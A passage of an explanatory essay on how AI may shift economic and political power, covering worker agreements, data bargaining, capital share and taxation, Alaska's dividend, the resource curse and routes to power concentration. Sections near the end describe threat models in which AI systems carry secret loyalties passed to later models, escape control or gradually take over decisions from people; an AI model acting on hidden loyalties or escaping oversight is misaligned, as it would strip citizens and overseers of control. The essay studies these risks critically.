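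The agreement's right to suspend consent is particularly valuable during a strike, which works by stopping the employer from earning money. Without that right, a company with a library of digital voices could keep producing games and earning money without the striking workers.

These agreements gave workers some control over AI without giving them any ownership of it. That supports Wernick's argument that people's rights against whoever holds the AI may matter more than who holds it. But the agreements bind only the companies that signed them, and a studio may still make fewer programmes. Distributed AI could make such agreements harder to enforce, since anyone with a cheap model could start a rival company that had never signed one. Writers and performers also had strong unions before AI arrived, while most accountants have none.

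### Seats on the board

Workers could instead share control of the company, including decisions about which AI to buy and how to use it. Germany provides an unusually good test of worker representation. Its larger companies have a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers, and the law long required stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats. In August 1994, a reform removed this requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones.

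*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before the reform with companies founded shortly after it. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so later differences probably came from the board seats. One common prediction was that the hold-up problem would arise with workers in the stronger position. Their representatives would demand higher wages after the company had invested, and owners would respond by investing less.

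Companies with worker representatives instead invested more and had more capital per worker. They also outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled workers. But they didn't pay higher wages than comparable firms or pass on more of their profits to workers, and capital's share of income rose.

The result suggests that worker representatives wouldn't necessarily stop a company from investing in AI, and might influence what it bought. It gives little reason to expect higher wages. The representatives in the study held only a third of the board seats, so the shareholders could always outvote them. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers generally hold half the seats, though shareholders can choose the chair, who has a casting vote. An equal or controlling vote might affect pay differently. The companies in the study were also deciding about machines and outsourcing in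 the years after 1994, when they had no technology that could do as many jobs as AI can now.

### Bargaining over data

Workers also produce some of the information that enables AI to replace them. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with an AI assistant. The least experienced agents improved most, while the best gained little speed and sometimes gave slightly worse answers. The assistant had learned from past customer conversations, including those handled by the best agents. An accountant whose software records how she deals with difficult clients may likewise be training the AI that replaces her.

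*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people who produce information should bargain over it together. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. Producers have relied on obstacles to copying, such as copyright and the effort of extracting useful ideas from a large body of text, but AI removes much of that effort. Vincent and colleagues fear that most of the value will then go to whoever has enough capital to exploit the information, and that other people will stop producing it or keep it secret.

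Under one proposal, journalists, researchers, artists and other groups would pool their data in organisations that represent them. These organisations would negotiate with AI companies over how the companies may use the data, what they must report and how much they pay. The groups would also try to block ways for companies to train on the data without an agreement. Researchers would develop ways to estimate how much particular data adds to a model, since neither side can easily judge an offer without such estimates.

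Pooling matters because a single contributor has almost nothing to bargain with. Suppose an AI company trains a tax model on records from 100,000 practices. The model would work just as well without any one practice's records, so the company would lose nothing by refusing to pay that practice. But if losing all the records would reduce the AI's value by $10,000 a year for every practice that used it, the practices could together bargain over $1 billion a year. Splitting that evenly with the company would give each practice $5,000 a year.

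The main objection is that such a group could be an illegal cartel. Competing sellers who agree on a price normally break antitrust law. American law exempts employees' unions, but freelancers, publishers and accountancy practices generally can't rely on that exemption. Vincent and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most fundamental obstacle and ask regulators to declare suitable groups legal. They admit that collective action could create a "labor cartel" that would be bad for markets, but argue that the AI companies already have far more power than the people whose data they use. That is a reasonable argument for allowing some groups, but regulators would still need a way to tell a fair price from an excessive one.

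Higher data prices could also help the largest AI companies. A company with billions in revenue can afford to license the work of a whole profession, while a small developer of open-weight models may not be able to. Vincent and colleagues suggest that some data could be free to everyone except the market leaders, which would reduce this problem. They think workers would still need to bargain even with open models, because closed models may stay ahead and because making money from an open model can take a lot of capital.

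Even successful bargaining might not help the accountants. Their working records usually belong to the practice or its clients, so the $5,000 would go to the partners unless the accountants had first negotiated a claim to it. A new agreement also couldn't undo what an AI company had already learned from their work. The accountants would have the most bargaining power over information that the companies don't yet have and will need regularly, such as how accountants apply next year's tax rules to unusual cases.

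## Income from owning AI when machines do most of the work

Collective agreements can protect accountants' pay only while employers need accountants. If machines did most of the work, wages would be a small share of total income, and people would live mainly on income from what they owned or on what others gave them.

### An economy of ten people

In a hypothetical economy, ten people earn equal wages and total income is 100. If the capital share is 35%, whoever owns the capital gets 35 and wages total 65, or 6.5 each. At a capital share of 90%, wages are only 1 each.

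| | Non-owner, if one person owns all the capital | That one owner | Each person, if everyone owns a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 100, capital share 35% | 6.5 | 41.5 | 10 |
| Income 100, capital share 90% | 1 | 91 | 10 |
| Income 1,000, capital share 90% | 10 | 910 | 100 |

In an economy with a total income of 100, a person who owns a tenth of the capital earns 3.5 from it when 35% of income goes to capital owners. If that share rises to 90%, the person earns 9 from capital, which is nine times the wage.

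A person's share of income can fall while her standard of living rises. In the bottom row, output has grown tenfold and the non-owner's share has dropped from 6.5% to 1%, but her income has risen from 6.5 to 10. With a 1% share, she would have become poorer if output had grown less than 6.5-fold. The economist David Ricardo came to fear this during the Industrial Revolution, when, as Paul Krugman explains, he concluded that machinery could lower wages even while it raised total output.

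Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If everyone earns the same wage and the same rate of return, then

Gini of income = capital share × Gini of wealth.

If one person in ten owns all the wealth, the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.9. The Gini coefficient for income is therefore about 0.32 when 35% of income goes to capital, and 0.81 when 90% does.

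### Trammell and Patel's argument

In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but that AI will probably make him right about the future. Their argument has four premises:

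- Advanced AI and robots will make capital a substitute for labour.
- The capital share will then rise towards 100% as owners accumulate machines.
- Wealth is already much more unequal than income.
- The rich will go on saving more and earning higher returns, so the gap will keep widening.

They conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. They don't predict when AI will become capable enough for this to happen.

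### Can machines replace labour?

Capital and labour have mostly complemented each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as a society accumulates hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. Trammell and Patel think this is why the capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers replace labour with capital when their relative price changes. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives an example in which wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker. The elasticity is then about 2. If the elasticity, σ, stays constant and markets are competitive, multiplying capital per worker by g multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by

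g^((σ − 1)/σ).

Suppose capital earns 35% of income and capital per worker doubles. Capital's share falls to about 21% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.5. It stays at 35% if σ is 1 and rises to about 43% if σ is 2. More capital per worker therefore raises capital's share only when σ is above 1.

Most past estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below that level. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't readily replace labour in the United States. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that it raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is far above the usual estimates. But these estimates come from machines that needed people to run and repair them, so they are poor evidence about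 machines that don't need people. To estimate when such machines will arrive, Trammell and Patel rely on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' median date for machines that can do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. They were surveyed in 2023, before much of AI's recent progress.

Even if machines could do everything, people might still pay for work because a human does it. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects spending to move towards such work as other goods become cheap, just as it once moved away from food. In Patel's June 2026 interview with him and Trammell, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints. They offered much more for a one-off print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the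 person's print but no less for the AI's.

Trammell replies in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that inventors, including AI ones, will keep creating new machine-made goods that compete with human work. He compares this to the soda market, where Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American sales in 1940 to under 20% today because companies invented so many other drinks. He expects the taste for human work to slow the fall in labour's share of income but not reverse it. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1% of US GDP, but Imas has a much wider group of jobs in mind, including doctors who explain a diagnosis in person. He admits that nobody has good data on how much extra people would pay for a human to do such work.

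### What would still be scarce

Very abundant capital might earn its owners almost nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) quotes a thought experiment by the economist Garett Jones, in which AI copies human workers so freely that capital becomes as plentiful as air and has no price, so capital's share of income would be zero. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that human labour would also be worth nothing if free machines could do the same work. Both points can be right, because the income would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land, energy or patents.

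The evidence on whether AI capital will become that cheap is mixed. According to Patel, the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen over the long run, even though the number of transistors has increased enormously. But he also says that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, because better models had made its computing power more valuable.

This limits how much the distributed world can raise people's incomes. If anyone can download a model, owning a copy saves money but doesn't bring in much, because nobody will pay much for something they could download themselves. Everyone could control capable AI while a few people owned the chips and power stations it ran on and collected most of the income. People who own shares in AI developers might also miss out on most of the gains. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth railways made possible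 went to people who bought and sold the goods carried by rail, rather than to the railways' owners.

### A rising share or a share near 100%

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the share of income that goes to capital, perhaps to 70% or 80%. He doubts that the share will approach 100%, which would require either that machines become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which a person has even a comparative advantage, or that capital keep growing without limit.

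The second route requires far more capital. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, raising capital's share of income from 35% to 90% would take about 280 times as much capital per worker, and raising it to 99% would take about 34,000 times as much.

Albrecht argues that obsolescence may stop accumulation long before that. Investors keep adding machines only if the return covers the machines' loss of value and compensates investors for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and investors want 3% for waiting, a new machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes AI a better substitute for workers, but it also makes last year's equipment obsolete.

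This argument is weaker than it looks, since chips lose value so quickly partly because newer ones do more for the same money. A company that spends the same amount each year can therefore keep increasing its computing power, even as the price of each old chip falls sharply.

People who own nothing could lose much of their income even if the capital share stopped well short of 100%. At a capital share of 70%, a non-owner in the ten-person economy would get 3, less than half of the original 6.5. Wages can also stay well above zero when the labour share is close to zero. Restrepo (2025) finds that when computers can do all economically valuable work, the labour share tends to zero, while wages tend towards the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the work. If the computing power to do an hour of an accountant's work cost $5, her wage would tend towards $5 an hour, even in an economy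 hundreds of times richer.

### Who owns capital now

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same rate of return, the Gini for income would also be about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

They expect a worse result because the rich own more of the kinds of capital that AI will make productive. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses aren't used to make robots or run data centres. In 2023, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the bottom half owned 1%. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9. Small investors also find it hard to buy into private companies, whose share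 of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

These figures normally leave out the right to a state pension, which is worth a lot to poorer households. But Social Security, the American state pension, depends mainly on taxes on wages, so it would need another source of money if wages dwindled.

Differences in saving could then widen the gap. Suppose two investors both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests 80% of that income and the other reinvests 50%. Their wealth grows by 8% and 5% a year, so after 50 years the ratio between their fortunes has roughly quadrupled. In the past, heirs often squandered fortunes and new founders overtook older wealthy families. Trammell and Patel expect both to happen less once AI systems start the companies and family trusts stop heirs from spending the capital.

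They are less sure that the rich will keep earning higher returns, because AI could help small investors value private companies and pool their savings. But even if everyone earned the same return, patient savers would still become richer than others.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

The tax would have to be global because owners can move their capital. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can send all her new investment to the other. At a return of 5%, she would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other after about a decade. At 100%, a possible return that Trammell and Patel consider for an automated economy, it would take less than a year.

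Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying even a global tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. With a 20% tax on capital income, capital has to earn 6.25% before tax. If it earns less, savers will spend their money instead of investing it, so firms will buy fewer machines, each worker will produce less and wages will fall.

Whether non-owners lose overall also depends on how the government uses the revenue. In the ten-person economy with one owner, suppose a 20% tax funds equal payments to everyone and the capital share doesn't change. At a capital share of 35%, the non-owners lose if the tax reduces output by more than about 10%. At 90%, they lose only if output falls by more than 64%, because their wages were already so low. Albrecht's objection is strong while most people live on wages, but it weakens as the capital share rises.

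Trammell and Patel accept that a tax that slows growth would be a bigger problem than it is now, because in an economy where machines build machines, less saving means permanently slower growth. Suppose the capital share is 90% and the tax cuts annual growth from 10% to 8%. A non-owner would start with 2.8 times the income she would have had without the tax, and it would take about 56 years for the slower growth to cancel out that gain.

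A consumption tax might do less harm. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in an economy driven by capital. But it wouldn't stop a few people from eventually owning all the capital.

### Abundance, new jobs and property rights

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that this would be a problem. He argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if machines can do every job, they can supply everyone with every good and service, so it may not matter who owns them. But someone with no wages, no capital and no payments from others can't buy food, however cheap it gets. Mowshowitz makes the same point and adds that a small tax would solve the problem. In the bottom row of the table, a 7% tax on capital income would give each of the nine non-owners 7, more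 than their whole income in the top row.

Thompson also expects people to find new work. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later 1% did, and most of the others had jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He thinks people will keep wanting art, company and entertainment from other people. He argues that if people still feel envy in a world of plenty, they will also still want human company, and that this desire creates jobs.

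Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, gives a different reason to expect jobs to last. In comments Mowshowitz quotes in *And once they take our jobs*, Krier argues that people will keep a role as long as a person working with AI does even slightly better than AI alone. But he told Mowshowitz he expected this period to last 10 to 20 years, so he disagrees with Trammell and Patel more about the transition than about the distant future. According to Albrecht, Krier's direct reply to them calls their endpoint a "knife-edge", meaning that only very exact conditions would produce it.

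Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel overlook a more basic problem, because they assume that people will still own most of the capital and that the law will protect their property, however large the fortunes or powerful the machines. If AI systems could own property and were better investors, they might end up owning nearly everything. If AI systems or a small group of people held all the real power, they could ignore existing property rights. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI this capable under the property laws of 2025.

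This objection applies equally to an economy where everyone owns a tenth. A share is a legal claim, worth something only while courts and police will enforce it. If they stopped, owning shares would matter very little compared with controlling the AI.

### Owning capital or receiving payments

The economist James Meade considered much the same future in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He feared that automation would create a few immensely rich owners, with many others working as their servants. One remedy he considered was a welfare state, which taxes the rich to top up the incomes of the poor. Another was a "property-owning democracy", in which most people own a substantial amount of capital. A third was public ownership that would pay everyone a social dividend.

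The philosopher John Rawls took up Meade's term. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he rejected welfare-state capitalism because it lets a small class own nearly all productive property, even if it guarantees everyone a decent minimum. He wanted capital and education spread widely from the start, rather than incomes corrected afterwards, so that citizens could deal with one another as equals.

In the ten-person economy with a capital share of 90%, a non-owner could reach an income of 10 by acquiring a tenth of the capital or by receiving a payment of 9. Either way she would have the same amount to spend, but she could sell the capital or borrow against it, and it might give her a vote in how companies are run. A legislature could cut the payment in its next budget. Imas worries that people who can't earn a living and rely on a basic income would be at the mercy of whoever was in power. They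 would depend on the government much as the accountants depend on a single AI supplier.

People who own shares can lose that source of income by selling them. In the early 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of insiders ended up owning much of Russian industry. Trammell and Patel suggest that a government might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, because someone who lost it in an automated economy would have no wages to rebuild it. A regular payment that people cannot sell avoids this risk.

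### Alaska's dividend

Alaska combines public ownership with payments to individuals. The state puts part of its oil income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, an investment fund that has paid nearly every resident an equal annual dividend since 1982, typically $1,000 to $2,000.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, examined whether Alaska's dividend led people to stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. One explanation is that some people chose to work less while the extra spending created jobs in local businesses. The evidence fits this, since employment responded more positively in industries that serve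 local customers than in those that sell elsewhere.

The study is good evidence that a modest dividend doesn't have to cause large numbers of people to stop working. It can't show what people would do with a payment large enough to live on, or how such a payment would work in an economy with few jobs.

Because the state owns the fund, Alaskans receive whatever dividend state politicians decide to pay. They can't sell their part of the fund or vote on its investments. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, which cut it to $1,022 per person, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

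### Public stakes in AI companies

In the June 2026 interview, Imas and Trammell discussed "universal basic capital", in which the government would give everyone shares. Imas said the hard part was choosing which shares to give. Patel imagined a government buying shares in Anthropic, and an unknown robotics company then taking over Anthropic's business. A very broad portfolio would reduce that risk, but it couldn't include companies that didn't exist yet or wouldn't sell shares to the government.

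Trammell suggested that the government buy the shares with money from a broad tax instead of seizing a well-known company. This would take time. Suppose the ten-person economy has a capital share of 90%, its capital costs ten times what it earns in a year, and output doesn't grow. A tax that raised 9 a year would buy 1% of the capital annually. After 20 years the public would own a fifth of it, which would add 1.8 to each person's annual income. Paying out the 9 in cash would give everyone 0.9 a year immediately, and the income from the shares would take ten years to reach that amount. Imas similarly said that universal basic capital wouldn't help people who lost their jobs six months after it began.

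A national scheme would also leave out people in other countries. An American fund could make every American an owner and do nothing for an accountant in Kenya. Poor countries have been catching up partly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can run without workers.

Such schemes spread income more reliably than control, because most small shareholders, like the pension savers who owned the single AI supplier, would let a fund manager vote for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed merging the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulating them like utilities. Anyone with savings could then buy a share of the profits, but there would be fewer AI developers. The proposal to turn failed companies' data centres into a public cloud would give more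 people access to computing power but no income.

A government that keeps the shares itself can choose whether to vote them. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters, so the managers stayed in charge. A fund that owned a fifth of every leading AI company and voted as it liked could be the largest shareholder in many of them. Even if every citizen received the same dividend, whoever appointed the fund's managers could gain influence over several competing AI developers.

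## Citizens' bargaining power against governments and companies

People who live on a dividend or a state payment depend on a government's willingness to keep paying. Governments have had a strong reason to keep their citizens reasonably content, because they couldn't function without them. Citizens' political bargaining power consists of what rulers would lose if people withheld their work, taxes, military service or consent, which includes everyday obedience as well as votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that democracies rely on most people obeying the law and paying their taxes willingly.

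The ten-person economy shows how much automation could change this. Suppose the government takes 30% of all income. When total income is 100 and wages are 65, the tax on wages raises 19.5, but a general strike would cost the government all 30 because the machines can't run without workers. If wages fell to 10 and the machines could run by themselves, a general strike would cost it only 3.

People also have power over companies, because they can resign, strike or stop buying. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and most consumers get their money by working. People who lost their wages would therefore lose power over companies both as workers and as customers.

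### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could make most people politically weak by making them economically unnecessary. Their argument has three premises:

1. Powerful actors, such as states and large companies, invest in people because people bring them money or can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI that can replace human labour will remove most of this need.
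3. States and companies that keep investing in people they don't need will fall behind those that stop.

They conclude that powerful actors will invest less in people, who will then lose much of their political voice.

The first premise covers schools, courts and roads, which make citizens more productive and so increase tax revenue. It also covers the free meals and laundry that Silicon Valley companies have offered scarce programmers. The premise is too cynical as a complete account of why governments help people, since many governments also care for people who will never work. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions matter, but think incentives have more influence in the long run.

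The second premise can hold even if people still want human workers. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine reply that a state that didn't need educated workers would have little reason to fund the school.

Support for the third premise comes from work by MacInnes and colleagues on how military competition shapes states. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely, partly because every sword needed a soldier. Cheap autonomous weapons wouldn't need one, so a government could have a large army without needing many people's loyalty. This difference limits the support that the iron example seems to give for distributing AI.

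However, competition might not force states to abandon their citizens, because supporting them could become cheap. In the ten-person economy, a 7% tax on capital income was enough to do this once output had grown tenfold. Pension spending already differs between countries by more than that. The third premise is more convincing when applied to political rights, because a government might fear that voters would slow it down in competing with its rivals.

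### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Many economists and political scientists believe in a "resource curse", in which this wealth leaves such states with worse government or slower growth. Drago and Laine think AI would have a similar effect, since a government could fund itself with taxes from a few AI companies. They expect AI to be worse than oil because it won't run out, and because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

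Some oil-rich governments do provide for their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Eibl and Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. A small elite controlled the money in both countries, so concentrated control alone can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and built a welfare state to prevent one.

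This suggests that people whom a state doesn't need for revenue can still bargain if they are dangerous enough. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and put it down with autonomous drones. They also point out that a ruler who becomes generous out of fear can stop being generous once the fear has passed.

### Do natural resources keep autocrats in power?

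Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea that resource wealth leads to autocracy. Earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, which can mislead. For example, weak institutions may keep a country autocratic and also leave it dependent on oil because other industries never developed. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no general link, and in many of their tests more resource wealth went with more democracy.

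Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, which cover 163 countries from 1800 to 2006. The original study, by Haber and Menaldo, included graphs of the histories of 53 countries that relied on resources. Greater reliance went with less democracy in 8 of them and with more democracy in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross objected that these graphs had no control group of countries without oil. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more.

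They also objected that most of the data came from years when oil hardly mattered. No country produced $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Andersen and Ross therefore kept Haber and Menaldo's statistical model but let the effect of oil change around 1980. They found no strong evidence that oil held back democracy before then, but it clearly did afterwards. Oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half their rate after 1980.

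Andersen and Ross think the cause was a change in ownership. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Autocrats could then use the money to cut taxes and reward supporters.

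This is unusually close to the comparison of two worlds, because the resource stayed the same while its ownership changed. It supports the second premise of the ownership claim, that people's lives change when ownership does. But it does not straightforwardly support distribution, because a few companies had controlled the oil before and a single government controlled it in each country afterwards. The change seems to have mattered because the new owner also ran the police and the army. If the same applies to AI, public ownership could strengthen an autocrat even if the government paid every citizen a dividend.

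It is hard to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of having more money, because oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove their explanation without better data on nationalisation. They estimate that after 1984 oil explained only about 3% of the variation over time in how democratic the oil producers were. Other studies they cite find that oil makes autocracies less likely to become democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. This seriously weakens the comparison with AI, because Drago and Laine fear that democracies will decline too.

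### Norway

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that became rich from oil without becoming less democratic. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it discovered oil, with capable officials, working courts, little corruption and a press that watched the government. They also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

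Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, suggests another possible explanation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives advice on careers tackling global problems, she put oil's share of government revenue at about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway's government gets most of its money from other sources, so it needs productive citizens. If nearly all its revenue came from AI, its institutions would face a much harder test.

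The Democratic Republic of Congo is evidence that institutions matter as well. According to Drago and Laine, it gets about a third of its revenue from mining, a share similar to Norway's from oil, yet it is among the world's five poorest countries and has a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule. We therefore can't predict how a government will treat its people from its share of resource revenue alone. But neither country shows what would happen to a strong democracy that hardly needed its citizens' work.

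### Keeping people useful

The Intelligence Curse proposes a three-part remedy: avert disasters, diffuse AI and democratise institutions. Averting disasters means building defences against misuse of AI and against AI systems that escape control, so that governments have less reason to centralise the technology. Drago and Laine distrust promises that centralised power will be temporary. They think better institutions are necessary but wouldn't be stable alone, because the incentives to neglect people would keep undermining those institutions.

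Diffusion would happen in two stages. At first, developers would concentrate on tools that make people more productive rather than on agents that replace them. For example, a small firm might adapt a model to its local knowledge and sell something that a large AI company didn't. This would give people time to acquire skills, savings and businesses. Later, when few could compete with AI, people would own it, set its goals and delegate the work to it.

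The first stage may be hard to prolong, because it lasts only while a person with AI does better work for the money than AI alone. Drago and Laine claim only that delaying its end would give politics time to adjust, not that it can last forever.

In the second stage, people would still have some bargaining power, but because of what they owned rather than because they were needed. If every citizen owned a tenth of the capital in the ten-person economy, the government would still depend on their taxes. But Hadshar points out that a government that no longer feared its citizens could seize a data centre and keep it running, whereas nobody can use a person's labour without her.

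### Hadshar's routes to extreme concentration

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Hadshar describes three routes, which could reinforce one another, by which a few people might come to make all the important political decisions. Large projects now need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and some of them could have refused. If AI did the work, a small group could act without anyone else's cooperation.

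- Power grabs: a head of state might have military AI trained to obey him personally rather than the law, or the head of an AI company might give its systems secret loyalties that they pass on to later models.
- Economic forces: governments might serve AI companies because those companies paid most of the taxes, or one country or company might grow until it produced nearly everything.
- Epistemic interference: secrecy, very rapid change, biased AI advisers or personalised persuasion might stop people from understanding what was happening in time to organise against it.

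A country that started with a quarter of global output and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would produce more than 99% of global output after about 25 years. Hadshar regards outgrowing the world in this way as speculative, since the country would have to keep an advantage that others would be trying hard to copy.

Elections might continue throughout. In the interview, Hadshar imagined an America in which AI systems supplied by technology companies help parties choose their candidates, and the candidates compete to offer voters the largest payments. In this scenario, voters get richer and have little reason to complain, while a few people make the decisions about foreign policy and investment.

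The most obvious objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, so they would resist. Hadshar accepts this as a reason for hope but argues that resistance might still fail. Events could move faster than institutions can respond, or people could be too confused or distracted to see what was happening. The leaders might also buy off their opponents, because anyone with some capital could become very rich. And leading companies and countries already pursue dominance in AI, even though this encourages their rivals to race them.

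Hadshar's answer is strongest if the change is sudden. If it is slow, people could resist while strikes are still effective. Hadshar thinks workers might even gain power for a time, because manual work could become more valuable while AI is automating office work but robots still do manual work badly. People could use that period to secure stronger legal protections, but they would have to act before they felt much poorer.

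Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, also objected that retired and unemployed people have political influence in democracies even though they do no paid work. Hadshar replied that most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produced much of what people read. Pensioners are also a weaker example than they seem, because the states that support them still need workers, and those workers expect to retire too.

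Power might also stay distributed without any special effort. AI may turn out less capable than Hadshar fears, or improve too steadily for one developer to get far ahead. Existing laws and the people who now hold power may be enough to stop newcomers from seizing it. A would-be dictator might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against him.

Having many AI developers would make it harder for one company to outgrow the rest or to place secretly loyal systems throughout a government. But it might not stop a head of state who wanted personally loyal AI soldiers, because one company could take the contract even if nine others refused. Stricter government control of the companies could make matters worse, because Hadshar warns that it makes a power grab by a company harder but one by a government easier.

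### Losing control without a dictator

Kulveit and colleagues raise the strongest objection to relying on distributed AI to keep people in control. They argue that people could lose control even if no small group ever took it, because competition would shift one decision after another to AI.

Suppose 100,000 accountancy practices each own their AI. The AI can prepare a tax return for $400, and having an accountant check it adds $200. The checks catch some errors, but clients can't easily tell which practices make errors, so most choose the $400 return. Every partner might prefer to keep people in charge, but those who do lose business. The same pressure would push companies to let AI make their investments, governments to let it run their administration, and armies to let it make decisions in battle.

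Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and other scarce resources. State payments could protect people from poverty but would give the state more power over them, since it would be supporting its citizens rather than depending on their taxes.

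Wide ownership of AI systems would preserve some of citizens' bargaining power. People would receive the income from the systems they owned and could use it to pay for food, lawyers and political campaigns. Companies would still have to compete for their business, and no single supplier could cut everyone off.

But wide ownership would not stop each owner from handing decisions to AI, or make a state need human soldiers again. It could even speed up the loss of control, since an owner with many rivals is under more pressure to move quickly. A single owner could keep people in charge without losing customers, although nothing would force it to. Owning wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

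One reply is that handing over a task need not mean giving up power. A client who hires a lawyer gives up many decisions but usually gains influence over the result. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems. If every citizen had one, AI systems would compete partly to serve people. This works only if people can judge what their delegates achieve and replace those that fail them. The pension savers who owned the single AI supplier could hardly judge or replace their fund manager in this way.

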